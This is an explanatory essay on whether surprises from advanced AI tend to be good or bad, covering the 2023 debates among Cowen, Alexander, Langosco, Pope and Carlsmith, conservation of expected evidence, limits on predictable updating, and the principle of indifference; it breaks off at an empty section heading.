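# Whether surprises from advanced AI have a predictable direction, good or bad

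## What counts as a surprise, and what its direction could mean

Advanced AI usually means systems that equal or surpass people at most work requiring thought, including scientific research. Forecasts of their effects range from new medicines and great wealth to human extinction, and nearly all forecasters expect to be wrong about something important. Some expect these surprises to be mostly bad, some expect many of them to be good, and others think nobody can tell which they will be.

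Whether people expect surprises to be good or bad affects how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco, describes a common argument about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what "advanced AI" means here). One person puts a high probability on AI wiping out humanity or taking control from it. Another replies that the future is hard to predict, so the probability should be lower. In one conversation the two people's estimates were about 10% and 0.5%, and in another they were 90% and 10%. The reply works only if whatever the first person has overlooked would tend to make the outcome better. Someone who thinks it would tend to make the outcome worse can agree that the future is hard to predict and still keep their estimate or raise it.

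### Whose surprise, and better than what

A surprise is an outcome to which a specified forecaster assigned a low probability, or which that forecaster did not consider at all. Its direction, also called its sign, is good if the outcome is better than that forecaster expected and bad if it is worse.

Suppose an engineer expects a new rocket to climb to 100 kilometres, and an outside critic expects it to explode on the pad. Both would like it to fly. It reaches 40 kilometres and drops into the sea, which is a bad surprise for the engineer and a good one for the critic. The AI researcher Quintin Pope relies on the same contrast in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that if the engineer turns out to be wrong about some unspecified part of the problem, the rocket is less likely to work, but if the critic turns out to be wrong, it is more likely to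 work. So the claim that surprises from AI will be bad is incomplete unless it specifies whose expectations it refers to, because the same future can disappoint optimists and relieve pessimists.

A bad outcome is not always a bad surprise. Someone who puts 90% on disaster would not be surprised by one, so they can consistently expect any large surprise to be good. The reverse is true for someone who puts 90% on success.

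Whether a surprise counts as "better" than expected depends on when it is judged, as well as on whose forecast it is compared with. The economist Tyler Cowen gives the example of the printing press in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also connects it with the Wars of Religion and, much later, with the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He has no doubt that the press was worth having. But people judging its effects in 1650 and in 1900 could reasonably have disagreed about whether they were good or bad overall.

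Low probability alone does not make something surprising in the everyday sense. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman point out that nobody expects a tree to have exactly 10,581 leaves, yet nobody is startled to learn that it does. Nor is it surprising when a couple of strangers win a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. They propose that surprise is fitting only if the fact is also significant to the person. If the winners are close friends, the same draw becomes very surprising. In forecasting, much of that significance comes from direction, meaning whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. The leaf count is neither, so it has no bearing on whether surprises tend to be good or bad, however improbable it was.

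Baras and Na'aman also distinguish what surprises people from what ought to surprise them. A man who sees his friends' bicycles outside his flat on his birthday and misses the hint will be surprised by the party inside, though he should have expected it. The definition above concerns only what the forecaster actually believed, so the party counts as a surprise. Whether a better forecaster would have foreseen it is a matter of skill and needs separate evidence, because a long run of bad surprises could mean that AI is treacherous or only that the forecaster was careless.

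### Missing possibilities, unlikely events and changed minds

The best-known classification of ignorance comes from a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter asked the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld distinguished things people know they know, things they know they do not know ("known unknowns"), and things they do not know they do not know ("unknown unknowns"). He added that the unknown unknowns had tended to be the difficult ones (CNN, 2002).

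For a forecaster, a known unknown is a possibility already on the list whose probability is uncertain. One example is the year in which an AI system first does all of a scientist's job. An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the list. It can be good, such as a cure that nobody was looking for, so Rumsfeld's remark that unknown unknowns are difficult doesn't imply that they are bad.

A possibility can be missing from the list in more than one way. Someone walking to work through a botanical garden has probably never considered whether they will meet a pink elephant there, but if asked, they would immediately say no. Baras and Na'aman treat this as an implicit expectation, and they allow that on some other matters a person may not have even an implicit expectation. Forecasters give a possibility a probability only once someone mentions it. If nobody does, it is hard to say afterwards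 how badly they misjudged it. The surprise still has a direction, because the outcome was better or worse than what they did expect.

An unexpected event is also different from a change in credence, the probability someone assigns to a claim. Two sixes in a row have a 1 in 36 chance, and nobody who sees them concludes that the dice are crooked. The strangers' lottery win is far less likely and gives no more reason to rethink anything. Baras and Na'aman imagine that Nostradamus had predicted centuries earlier that a couple of that name would win that exact sum. The draw would be no less likely, but it would now be a reason to revise some deeply held beliefs about what people can foresee.

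Credence can also move a long way without anything unlikely happening. A gambler who holds half the tickets in a lottery goes from 50% to certainty at the draw, and neither result was improbable. Credence can even move without any event. The fraction 1/89 equals 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 and so on, with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each the sum of the two before it) in successive decimal places. Under standard probability theory this was certain all along, but people find it surprising because they had not worked it out. Much of the debate about AI rests on long chains of argument, so some of the surprises may well come from discovering a step that was always wrong or an easy solution that was always there.

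Suppose a forecaster gave a 5% chance to an AI system winning a scientific prize this year, and the system wins. This may have been the one time in twenty, or the forecaster's overall picture of the field may have been wrong, in which case many of their other probabilities have to change too. The claim that "the surprises will be bad" is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that harmful events forecasters thought unlikely will happen, or that people's credence in disaster will rise as they learn more. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

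### Four questions in one phrase

To ask whether surprises have a "predictable direction" is to ask at least four things at once:

1. Are most surprises bad?
2. Is the average surprise bad, once the sizes of gains and losses are added up?
3. Is the typical surprise bad, in the sense of the median, the one in the middle when all are ranked from worst to best?
4. Do the bad surprises cost more than the good ones bring in, one against one?

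The same set of surprises can support optimism, pessimism or neither, depending on how their direction is measured. Suppose a long project meets a series of surprises, all of which the forecaster had thought unlikely or had not thought of. Each has a 90% chance of leaving the result 1 unit better than forecast and a 10% chance of leaving it 9 units worse. Most surprises are then good, and the median surprise is +1, but the average is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −9) = 0. The worst surprise is nine times the size of the best.

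Changing the numbers a little gives other combinations. The first row of the table is the example just described.

| Odds for each surprise | Share that are good | Average | Median | Largest loss : largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10: +1; 1 in 10: −9 | 90% | 0 | +1 | 9 : 1 |
| 9 in 10: +1; 1 in 10: −19 | 90% | −1 | +1 | 19 : 1 |
| 9 in 10: −1; 1 in 10: +19 | 10% | +1 | −1 | 1 : 19 |

Increasing the rare loss from 9 to 19 leaves the count and the median unchanged but makes the average negative. Anyone who watched such a project briefly would probably see a series of pleasant surprises and conclude that the direction was good. The bottom row shows the pattern that investors in new companies hope for, where most ventures disappoint but one earns enough to cover the losses from the rest.

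The questions about most surprises and about the median usually have the same answer, because if more than half of surprises are bad, the median one is bad too. The answers can differ when many surprises are neutral and "most" only means that one side outnumbers the other. If 40 surprises out of 100 are bad, 35 are neutral and 25 are good, the bad outnumber the good, but the median is neutral.

People who seem to contradict each other on AI are sometimes answering different questions from this list. Langosco writes that "almost all surprises are bad", which is a claim about the count. Cowen's prediction that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad is about the total, and he admits that the absolute quantity of bad disruptions will be high. The two do disagree, and Cowen is writing about upheavals in general, while Langosco means errors in his own picture of AI. Still, both claims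 could be true in a world with many moderate bad surprises and a few enormous good ones. A loss that no later good surprise can make up may also deserve more weight than its size alone suggests.

### Why a capability surprise has no fixed sign

Many surprises in AI so far have been about capability, with a system turning out more or less able than forecasters expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the dangers of AI, says on the Bankless podcast that he did not see ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion coming (*Full Transcript*). We cannot tell from this whether the surprises were good or bad.

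Faster progress brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to prepare, especially to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A more capable system can do more harm if it pursues something else, so the value of extra capability depends on whether alignment has kept up.

A rough calculation shows how the sign can flip. Suppose a powerful system arrives *y* years earlier than forecast and each year of having it is worth *b*. Suppose too that the lost preparation time raises the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, and that the disaster would cost *L*. Early arrival is a good surprise if

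*y* × *b* > Δ*p* × *L*

and a bad one if the inequality runs the other way. Let the system come five years early. If a disaster would cost as much as 50 years of benefits, the early arrival is good news unless it raises the probability of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. If a disaster would cost as much as 1,000 years of benefits, half a percentage point is enough to make it bad news. The figures are invented, but they show that two people can agree about every technical fact and put opposite signs on the same breakthrough.

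In practice, people disagree about the sign. Cowen sees immense benefits in making intelligence more freely available, and he thinks AI can help with other threats to human survival, which would shrink Δ*p* or even make it negative. Langosco lists a late arrival of AGI, and slow progress after the first crude versions of it, among the surprises that would definitely be useful. He also argues that a safety plan built on specific assumptions about what the first very capable systems can do is likely to fail if those assumptions are wrong, a difficulty the calculation leaves out. A system that is weaker than forecast in some respects and stronger in others could upset such a plan even if it arrived no earlier than expected.

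### The positions

The main positions on direction come from exchanges in the first half of 2023. Yudkowsky argued on Bankless that being wrong about a first attempt seldom makes it easier, and compared it to building a first rocket. Pope answered that a pessimist who turns out to be wrong should, on average, become more hopeful. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" towards every specific scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty is no reason to feel reassured. In June Langosco defended confident predictions of disaster against the charge that they ignore uncertainty. An older position, from probability theory, is that a consistent forecaster expects no net surprise in either direction. A consistent forecaster is one whose credences obey the rules of probability and who revises them by Bayes' rule,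 the standard formula for learning from evidence.

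## Why a consistent forecaster expects no net surprise

If a forecaster expects next year's evidence, on average, to make an AI catastrophe look more likely than it does today, they have a reason to raise their estimate now. Once they have raised it far enough, they no longer expect future evidence to push it higher on average.

### The derivation

Let *H* be the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, and let *E* be some piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Every world in which *H* is true either contains *E* or lacks it, so

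P(*H*) = P(*H* and *E*) + P(*H* and not *E*)

The chance of *H* and *E* together is the chance of *E* multiplied by the chance of *H* given *E*, written P(*H* | *E*). The same goes for "not *E*", which gives

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule will update their credence in *H* to P(*H* | *E*) if they see *E* and to P(*H* | not *E*) if they don't. Their credence today, P(*H*), equals the average of these two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each. With more than two possible results, today's credence still equals the weighted average over all of them.

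People who write about AI risk mostly call this conservation of expected evidence. LessWrong's entry on the term notes that it is also the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations. Statisticians say that the credences form a martingale, a sequence in which the average of the next number, given everything so far, equals the present one.

The same algebra applies to how good the future will be. If every possible future is given a value, today's expected value equals the average of the expected values the forecaster may hold tomorrow. The same reasoning extends to the day when everyone knows the outcome, so the average gap between the outcome and today's forecast is zero. This is exactly what "no net surprise" means. It answers only one of the four questions about direction, the one about the average.

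Most people planning a project admit that some setback is likely, and almost any setback would delay the finish, yet they plan as if everything will go smoothly. They could move the deadline without knowing which setback it will be. A commenter gives this example under *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”*. The essay discusses Yudkowsky's remark that, after learning more about a subject, he had sometimes realised he could have foreseen which way almost any specific fact would push him. It treats this apparent breach of the theorem as a way to discover that one's starting estimate is off. The estimate needs correcting only if the pushes don't cancel out, since, as another commenter points out, many small moves one way can balance a rare large move the other way.

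### A safety test that usually brings good news

Suppose a forecaster has 10% credence that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe, and its developers are about to run a safety test. In worlds where the catastrophe is coming, the system fails the test half the time. In the other worlds it fails 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 equally likely worlds, the results come out like this:

| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
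|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No catastrophe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| Credence in catastrophe afterwards | 50/95 ≈ 52.6% | 50/905 ≈ 5.5% | |

The probability-weighted average of the two later credences is (0.095 × 52.6%) + (0.905 × 5.5%) = 5% + 5% = 10%, which equals the forecaster's initial credence.

Yet the forecaster can be 90.5% sure that the news will be reassuring. A pass lowers their credence by about 4.5 percentage points, while a failure raises it by about 42.6 points. A failure therefore moves their credence roughly nine and a half times as far as a pass, but is roughly nine and a half times less likely. The forecaster can't drop to 5.5% before the test on the grounds that the system will probably pass, because that would ignore the 95 worlds in which it fails.

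### Why consistent forecasts can drift

*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* argues that people can sometimes predict which way they will change their mind, although the theorem is often overstated as a rule that they can't. The overstated rule holds exactly in symmetric cases, such as a credence of 50% with evidence equally likely to point either way. But if someone is nearly sure of a universal law, a single counterexample would destroy their belief, so each day without one should strengthen it slightly. They can be about as confident of that slow rise as they are of the law.

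Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, attributes this kind of drift to skew, meaning that possible future credences are spread unevenly around today's credence, and only their mean has to equal it. Deadlines are one cause of skew. If the question is whether a head of state will die before a given date, each uneventful week leaves less time for it to happen, so the forecast should usually fall slightly and very occasionally jump.

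The other cause is more general. In January 2022 the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed should have expected the next relevant news to favour him, because they thought he would probably win. Lewis suggests that they might move to 63% on favourable news and 54% on unfavourable news. If favourable news is twice as likely, the average is still 60%. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should normally expect to become less worried as they learn more, and someone who thinks it is likely should expect to become more worried.

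AI may be an exception. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who believes that AI will cause an apocalypse unless somebody solves alignment first, and that the timing of a solution is unpredictable. Every year without a solution should make this person more worried. Suppose there are ten years left, with a 10% chance of a solution in each. The person's credence in an apocalypse starts at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. After one year, it has a 90% chance of rising to about 39% and a 10% chance of falling to zero. The most likely news is bad here, whereas it was good in the safety test, but the forecaster expects no net surprise in either case.

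A long run of updates in one direction is weak evidence that a forecaster is reasoning badly. Lewis recommends checking calibration instead. Events to which a forecaster gives 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether 80% was their first estimate or their tenth. Checking this requires a record over many questions. Lewis also warns against being impressed by forecasters because the crowd keeps moving toward their estimates. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% on each of ten questions, and one forecaster gives 99%. The crowd will move toward that forecaster's estimate on about nine of the questions, but the forecaster's accuracy score will still be worse than the crowd's.

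Even when a trend in a forecaster's beliefs is a sign of error, jumping to where it seems to be heading may be the wrong correction. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes hearing one person after another announce the same new belief. If they all rely on the same evidence, a listener who becomes a little more confident each time may be counting that evidence repeatedly, and should lower their confidence again.

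### A limit on how far worry can climb

Skew lets a forecaster predict the direction of a change, but consistency limits how likely they can think a large rise is. *Predictable updating about AI risk*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), gives the rule of thumb that nobody should put more than a 50% chance on their credence in a claim doubling, or more than a 10% chance on it growing tenfold. In general, the chance that a credence ever reaches *k* times its present value is at most 1 in *k*.

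To prove this, let *p* be today's credence, and let *q* be the chance that the credence reaches *kp* before a chosen final date.

1. Take the histories in which it does reach *kp*. From that moment the martingale property applies afresh, so in these histories the average credence on the final date is at least *kp*.
2. In all the other histories the credence on the final date is at least zero, because no probability is negative.
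3. Over all histories together, the average final credence is therefore at least *q* × *kp*. But that average has to equal *p*, so *q* × *kp* ≤ *p*, and *q* ≤ 1/*k*.

The limit holds however late the final date is, so it also holds for "ever". The general result is called Ville's inequality, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces it to work that Ville published in 1939. The chance is exactly 1 in *k* when the credence must either reach exactly *kp* or fall to zero. In the safety test, a failure multiplies the credence by about 5.3, so the limit is about 19%, but the actual chance is 9.5% because a pass doesn't reduce the credence to zero.

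There is no similar limit on falls in credence. In the safety test, the credence has a 90.5% chance of nearly halving. But the limit on rises also applies to a pessimist's credence that things will go well. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, and should think there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. Carlsmith makes this point against people who are nearly certain of disaster, though he aims most of his examples at sceptics.

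The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, once put the risk at about one in five million. He has since called even that too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. But anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2%. Carlsmith also considers someone who puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for doom. If they see a 10% chance that one will, and would then put the risk above 1%, they should already put it above 0.1%.

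*Predictability of future credence changes* (Pruss, 2023) proves a related result: someone who updates in separate steps can't be sure that their credence will ever be higher than it is now. If they were sure, they could stop at the first rise, and their average credence at stopping would be above today's, which is impossible for a consistent forecaster. The proof fails when updating is continuous. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, a cable engineer will come after 8 am and no later than 4 pm, with morning and afternoon equally likely. The customer can be sure at 8 that an afternoon visit will come to look more likely, because however early the engineer comes, there will be some wait first. But by any particular time the engineer may already have come, so the customer's average credence at that time is still 50%.

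### Expecting to be more frightened up close

Carlsmith wrote his essay because he kept seeing people break these rules. When a model such as GPT-4 improves on its predecessors, many people who had been calm about AI become much more worried. That makes sense if they hadn't expected such progress, but many of them, including Carlsmith, had expected it, at least in the abstract. He compares them to recruits who would have agreed, before leaving for the war, that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die. The recruits believed this without feeling it, so experiencing it still changed their minds.

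He illustrates the mistake with a numerical example about GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would have 50% credence in doom if it were and 10% if it weren't. Their credence in doom today should be (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%. But the scary case feels less real from a distance, so they put only 20% on doom in that case and arrive at 18% overall. They would then agree that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. If that happens, they will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

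In a 2021 report on AI risk, Carlsmith put the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would arrive by then at 65%. Together these imply that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. By his own rule, he should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely.

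People who expect to be more worried later should be more worried now, if they trust their later judgement. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, because his later self will have more data, but he allows for exceptions. For example, someone afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the general principle as deference to one's future self, and amends it for cases where that self has lost information.

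Some foreseeable increase in worry is still legitimate. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign a mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The passengers' chance of death is therefore 8%. Four times out of five, no sign will appear and the chance will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. People who expect advanced AI and see a small risk in it may be in a similar position, becoming more worried as it approaches and less worried afterwards. This requires that they can't tell in advance whether the AI will be dangerous, just as the passengers can't tell a big waterfall from a small one. The rise is also only two percentage points. Someone who jumps to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something else or started with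 the wrong estimate.

### One forecaster's average and another's surprise

The theorem is about a forecaster's errors, and people can expect terrible outcomes without expecting their forecasts to be too high or too low on average. It therefore gives someone who puts a 90% probability on disaster no reason to move towards 50%.

A consistent forecaster can still predict another person's surprises. In the safety test example, suppose an optimist starts at 10% and a pessimist at 50%, and they agree about how reliable the test is. Each expects no net surprise for themselves but can predict how the other's estimate will move on average. The pessimist would go to 91% after a failure and 34% after a pass. The optimist thinks a pass is very likely, and so expects the pessimist's estimate to fall, on average, from 50% to about 40%. The pessimist puts the chance of a failure at 27.5%, and so expects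 the optimist's estimate to rise, on average, from 10% to about 18%.

A pessimist can warn, without contradiction, that more hopeful people will be badly surprised. Langosco's claim is harder to read that way because it concerns his own errors. It may explain why his estimate of the chance of disaster is already high, but it can't be a reason for him to expect future news to raise that estimate on average.

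The average in the theorem also uses the forecaster's own probabilities, which may not match how often things happen. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyzes this mismatch. With two possible results, the average credence drifts by the error in the assumed frequency of one result, multiplied by the gap between the credences the forecaster would hold after each result. If systems like the one in the example fail the test 20% of the time rather than the assumed 9.5%, the drift is 10.5% × 47 points, and the average credence ends up near 15%. A forecaster with a bad model of AI can therefore face a long series of surprises in one direction while obeying every rule of probability.

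### Real forecasters and unlisted results

Real people are not consistent forecasters. The size of the swings in their forecasts can show this, but the swings alone don't prove it, since consistent forecasts also go up and down, as *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019) argues in defence of election forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squares of all the changes in a credence and compare the total with the fall in uncertainty, which they measure as *p*(1 − *p*). For a consistent forecaster, the two are equal on average. Among more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, the total was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. For prices on a large sports-betting market, the two were close to equal.

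People and language models also depart from the theorem in other ways. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 as they reasoned step by step. In 51 of 54 set-ups, the higher a model's starting credence, the more its later reasoning tended to raise it. All three studies found systematic errors in updating, but none found a general lean towards good or bad outcomes. Whether forecasts about AI have leaned one way has to be checked against their own record.

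Carlsmith argues against keeping an old estimate just to stay consistent. He imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then one in 10⁴⁰, and are accused of making a change they should have thought almost impossible. The accusation is silly because they had never worked out what to expect of their own future estimates. He says that someone whose low estimate of AI risk starts to look foolish should just say "oops" and change it.

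The derivation also requires that the possible results on the right-hand side cover everything that could happen. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states this condition for Bayesian reasoning in general, where the reasoner must first settle on all the explanations that may be possible. Suppose the developers in the example learn that their test was measuring the wrong thing. The table has no column for this, because it is neither a pass nor a failure. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that in such cases nobody can check an update against Bayes' rule, because there was no earlier belief about the event. A forecaster can reserve some probability for "something else", but to include it in the average they would also have to know what they would believe if it happened.

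## Whether ignorance leaves the direction open

A forecaster who doesn't know what their list of possibilities leaves out may decide that they can't know whether the omissions would make the outlook better or worse. On this view, surprises from advanced AI have no predictable direction because people know too little about the effects of radical new technology. Some people who hold this view mean that good and bad surprises are equally likely. Others mean that nobody can put a probability on either, which doesn't commit them to 50%.

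### Cowen's case for agnosticism

The best-known statement of the view in the AI debate is Cowen's March 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fire and printing. People can imperfectly forecast the short-term effects of such a technology, but they are bad at forecasting the medium or long term. He imagines someone objecting to fire because everything will burn and it could kill everyone. Fire does kill people, but he thinks it was right on balance to go ahead with it.

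He concludes that every specific story about the distant future is unlikely, including the one in which AI wipes out humanity. A detailed case for that story only puts it on a par with many other remote possibilities.

Cowen's more interesting argument is that people come to believe such a case because destruction is easier than creation, and also easier to describe. Someone at the start of the coal age could have pictured a mine explosion, but probably not an electricity grid with its power stations, meters and repair crews. Extinction can be described in one sentence, but a good future depends on many things fitting together that nobody can yet describe. So Cowen says that the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they will become. He appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets produce an order that no one planned or could have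 planned. If Hayek was right, failing to see how a future would work is poor evidence that it won't.

Cowen can therefore accept that AI might be dangerous and still discount the pessimists' confidence, since their method would have made them confident whether or not it was. He supports practical work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

He also considers the obvious question of whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and AI at least offers them something in return.

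### Alexander's reply

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he too thinks humanity will probably survive, but he objects to inferring that from uncertainty. He tries three versions of Cowen's case and says he has trouble finding a strong one.

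Perhaps Cowen means that hardly anything ever threatens to kill off humanity, so without strong evidence the estimate of the risk should stay near zero. Alexander asks what people should think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that wouldn't make the ship safe. There are no similar past cases from which to calculate a base rate, or frequency of disaster.

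People can compare AI with more than one set of past events. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But by Alexander's count, one species of human ancestor has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

Both counts are weaker than they look, because people could only count inventions they had survived, and a species that gradually turns into another hasn't obviously lost to it. Alexander doesn't believe the 100% figure. He uses it to show that the answer depends on which comparison one chooses, and that Cowen hasn't argued for his choice.

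Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium. They might be long dead, or on their way to colonise Venus. With a hundred such stories, the chance that they kill everyone seems to be 1%, and thinking of another hundred would halve it. Alexander replies that the stories aren't equally likely or equally specific. In one of his examples, an alien religion requires its followers to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That story shouldn't be given as much probability as "the aliens want to study us".

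Under the remaining reading, a claim that nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. They also had no evidence that it didn't, and the virus turned out to spread between people.

These replies are good objections to treating ignorance as reassurance, and Cowen's essay is easy to read as doing this. He calls extinction a "distant possibility" without giving a number, and Alexander points out that this could mean 1% or 33%. Cowen also predicts that AI will do more good than harm, which doesn't follow from radical agnosticism. He needs some evidence about direction to support that prediction, such as the record of earlier technologies.

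Alexander doesn't discuss the claim that upheaval is coming with or without AI. If that claim is true, ignorance about AI isn't by itself a reason to refuse it, nor is it a reason to accept it, since AI may add to the other dangers instead of replacing them. People could also wait a few years and keep most of the benefits. Cowen rejects waiting partly because he thinks international cooperation is impossible and China would get ahead, which is itself a forecast about the medium term.

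### How far to discount a long argument

Alexander quotes Cowen's passage about long argument but doesn't answer it in any of his three reconstructions. He says his own 33% estimate comes from having thought about the question a lot, which is the process Cowen distrusts.

If Cowen is right about the bias, we can use the previous section's methods to calculate how much it should matter. Suppose someone starts with 10% credence in a catastrophe and then argues about it for years. They end up pessimistic in 90% of worlds where the catastrophe is coming, but also in 60% of safe worlds, because doom is so easy to describe. Out of 1,000 worlds, they become pessimistic in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 safe ones. If they find themselves pessimistic, their credence should therefore be 90/630, or about 14%. If pessimism were equally common in both kinds of world, it should stay at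 10%.

So the bias can cancel the effect of a long argument, but it can't push the credence below where it started. It could do that only if long argument produced pessimists more often in safe worlds than in dangerous ones, and Cowen gives no reason to think it does. Anyone who ends with a low estimate must have begun with a low one, so we are back to the dispute about base rates. The bias would also make calm people more informative than worried ones. In the example, only 10 of the 370 worlds where the person stays calm are dangerous, or about 3%.

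Cowen's evidence for the bias is that he keeps reading accounts by people who have argued themselves into worrying about AI. People who argued themselves out of it may have had less to write about. Destruction may also be easy to describe because there are more ways for things to go wrong than right, in which case some of the pessimism is accurate.

### Why equal probabilities don't settle it

Someone who accepts Alexander's objections may give good and bad surprises the same probability because that seems neutral. They are relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be equally probable if the evidence favours none of them. But the probabilities it gives depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

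Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI will surprise them once. They start with two outcomes, a surprise better than they expected and one worse, and give each the same probability. Then they try splitting the good surprise into four, or the bad one instead, and each time give all five outcomes the same probability.

| Outcomes on the list | Good surprise | Bad surprise | Average, if each is worth +1 or −1 |
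|---|---|---|---|
| Better; worse | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New medicines; cheap energy; fewer wars; faster science; worse | 80% | 20% | +0.6 |
| Better; engineered disease; mass unemployment; dictatorship; loss of control over AI | 20% | 80% | −0.6 |

The direction changes from neutral to good to bad from row to row, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) illustrates it with the colour of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are *n* different colours, it is 1 in *n*. There is also no natural list of colours, because turquoise may or may not count as separate from blue and green.

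Greaves notes that the problem is often worse for continuous quantities. Suppose building an AI system as good as a human scientist will take between one and ten years, and we know nothing more. If we spread the probability evenly over the years, there is about an 11% chance that it will take less than two. But we could equally well spread the probability evenly over the speed of progress, which ranges from a tenth of the work per year to all of it. Finishing in less than two years means doing more than half the work per year, which now has a probability of about 56%.

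Alexander's own advice has the same problem. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it 50%. Applied to the starship, this rule would give 50% each to the aliens being peaceful missionaries, being peaceful traders and killing everyone. Only one of these can be true, but the probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander doesn't apply his rule to the starship, and says he isn't sure which base rate to use.

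### When unforeseen effects cancel

Philosophers have a longer-running version of this debate, about whether people can know enough about the consequences of their actions to be guided by them. James Lenman argued in 2000 that they can't. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument is that many important actions, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people will later exist. Such actions have massive effects that nobody can trace, so the effects people can foresee are only a tiny part of the total.

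Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child it is. That child and its descendants will do things that others wouldn't have done, and one of the descendants may be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

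Greaves shows that the good and bad effects of an act over thousands of years will almost certainly not balance out. If each of *n* unforeseen effects is independently worth +1 or −1, with equal chances, the average size of the total, whether positive or negative, grows in proportion to √*n*. With 10,000 effects it is about 80, which easily outweighs the good of helping one person cross a road.

The helper's expectations do balance, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The unforeseen effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, so the helper can decide by the effects they can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She argues that the principle of indifference is sound in such cases, though she concedes that nobody yet knows how to state it in a way that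 avoids the problem of multiple partitions.

Simple cluelessness is the clearest case of surprises without a predictable direction. A large surprise is almost certain, but its expected value is zero, and no amount of thought will show whether it will be good or bad.

### When the reasons conflict

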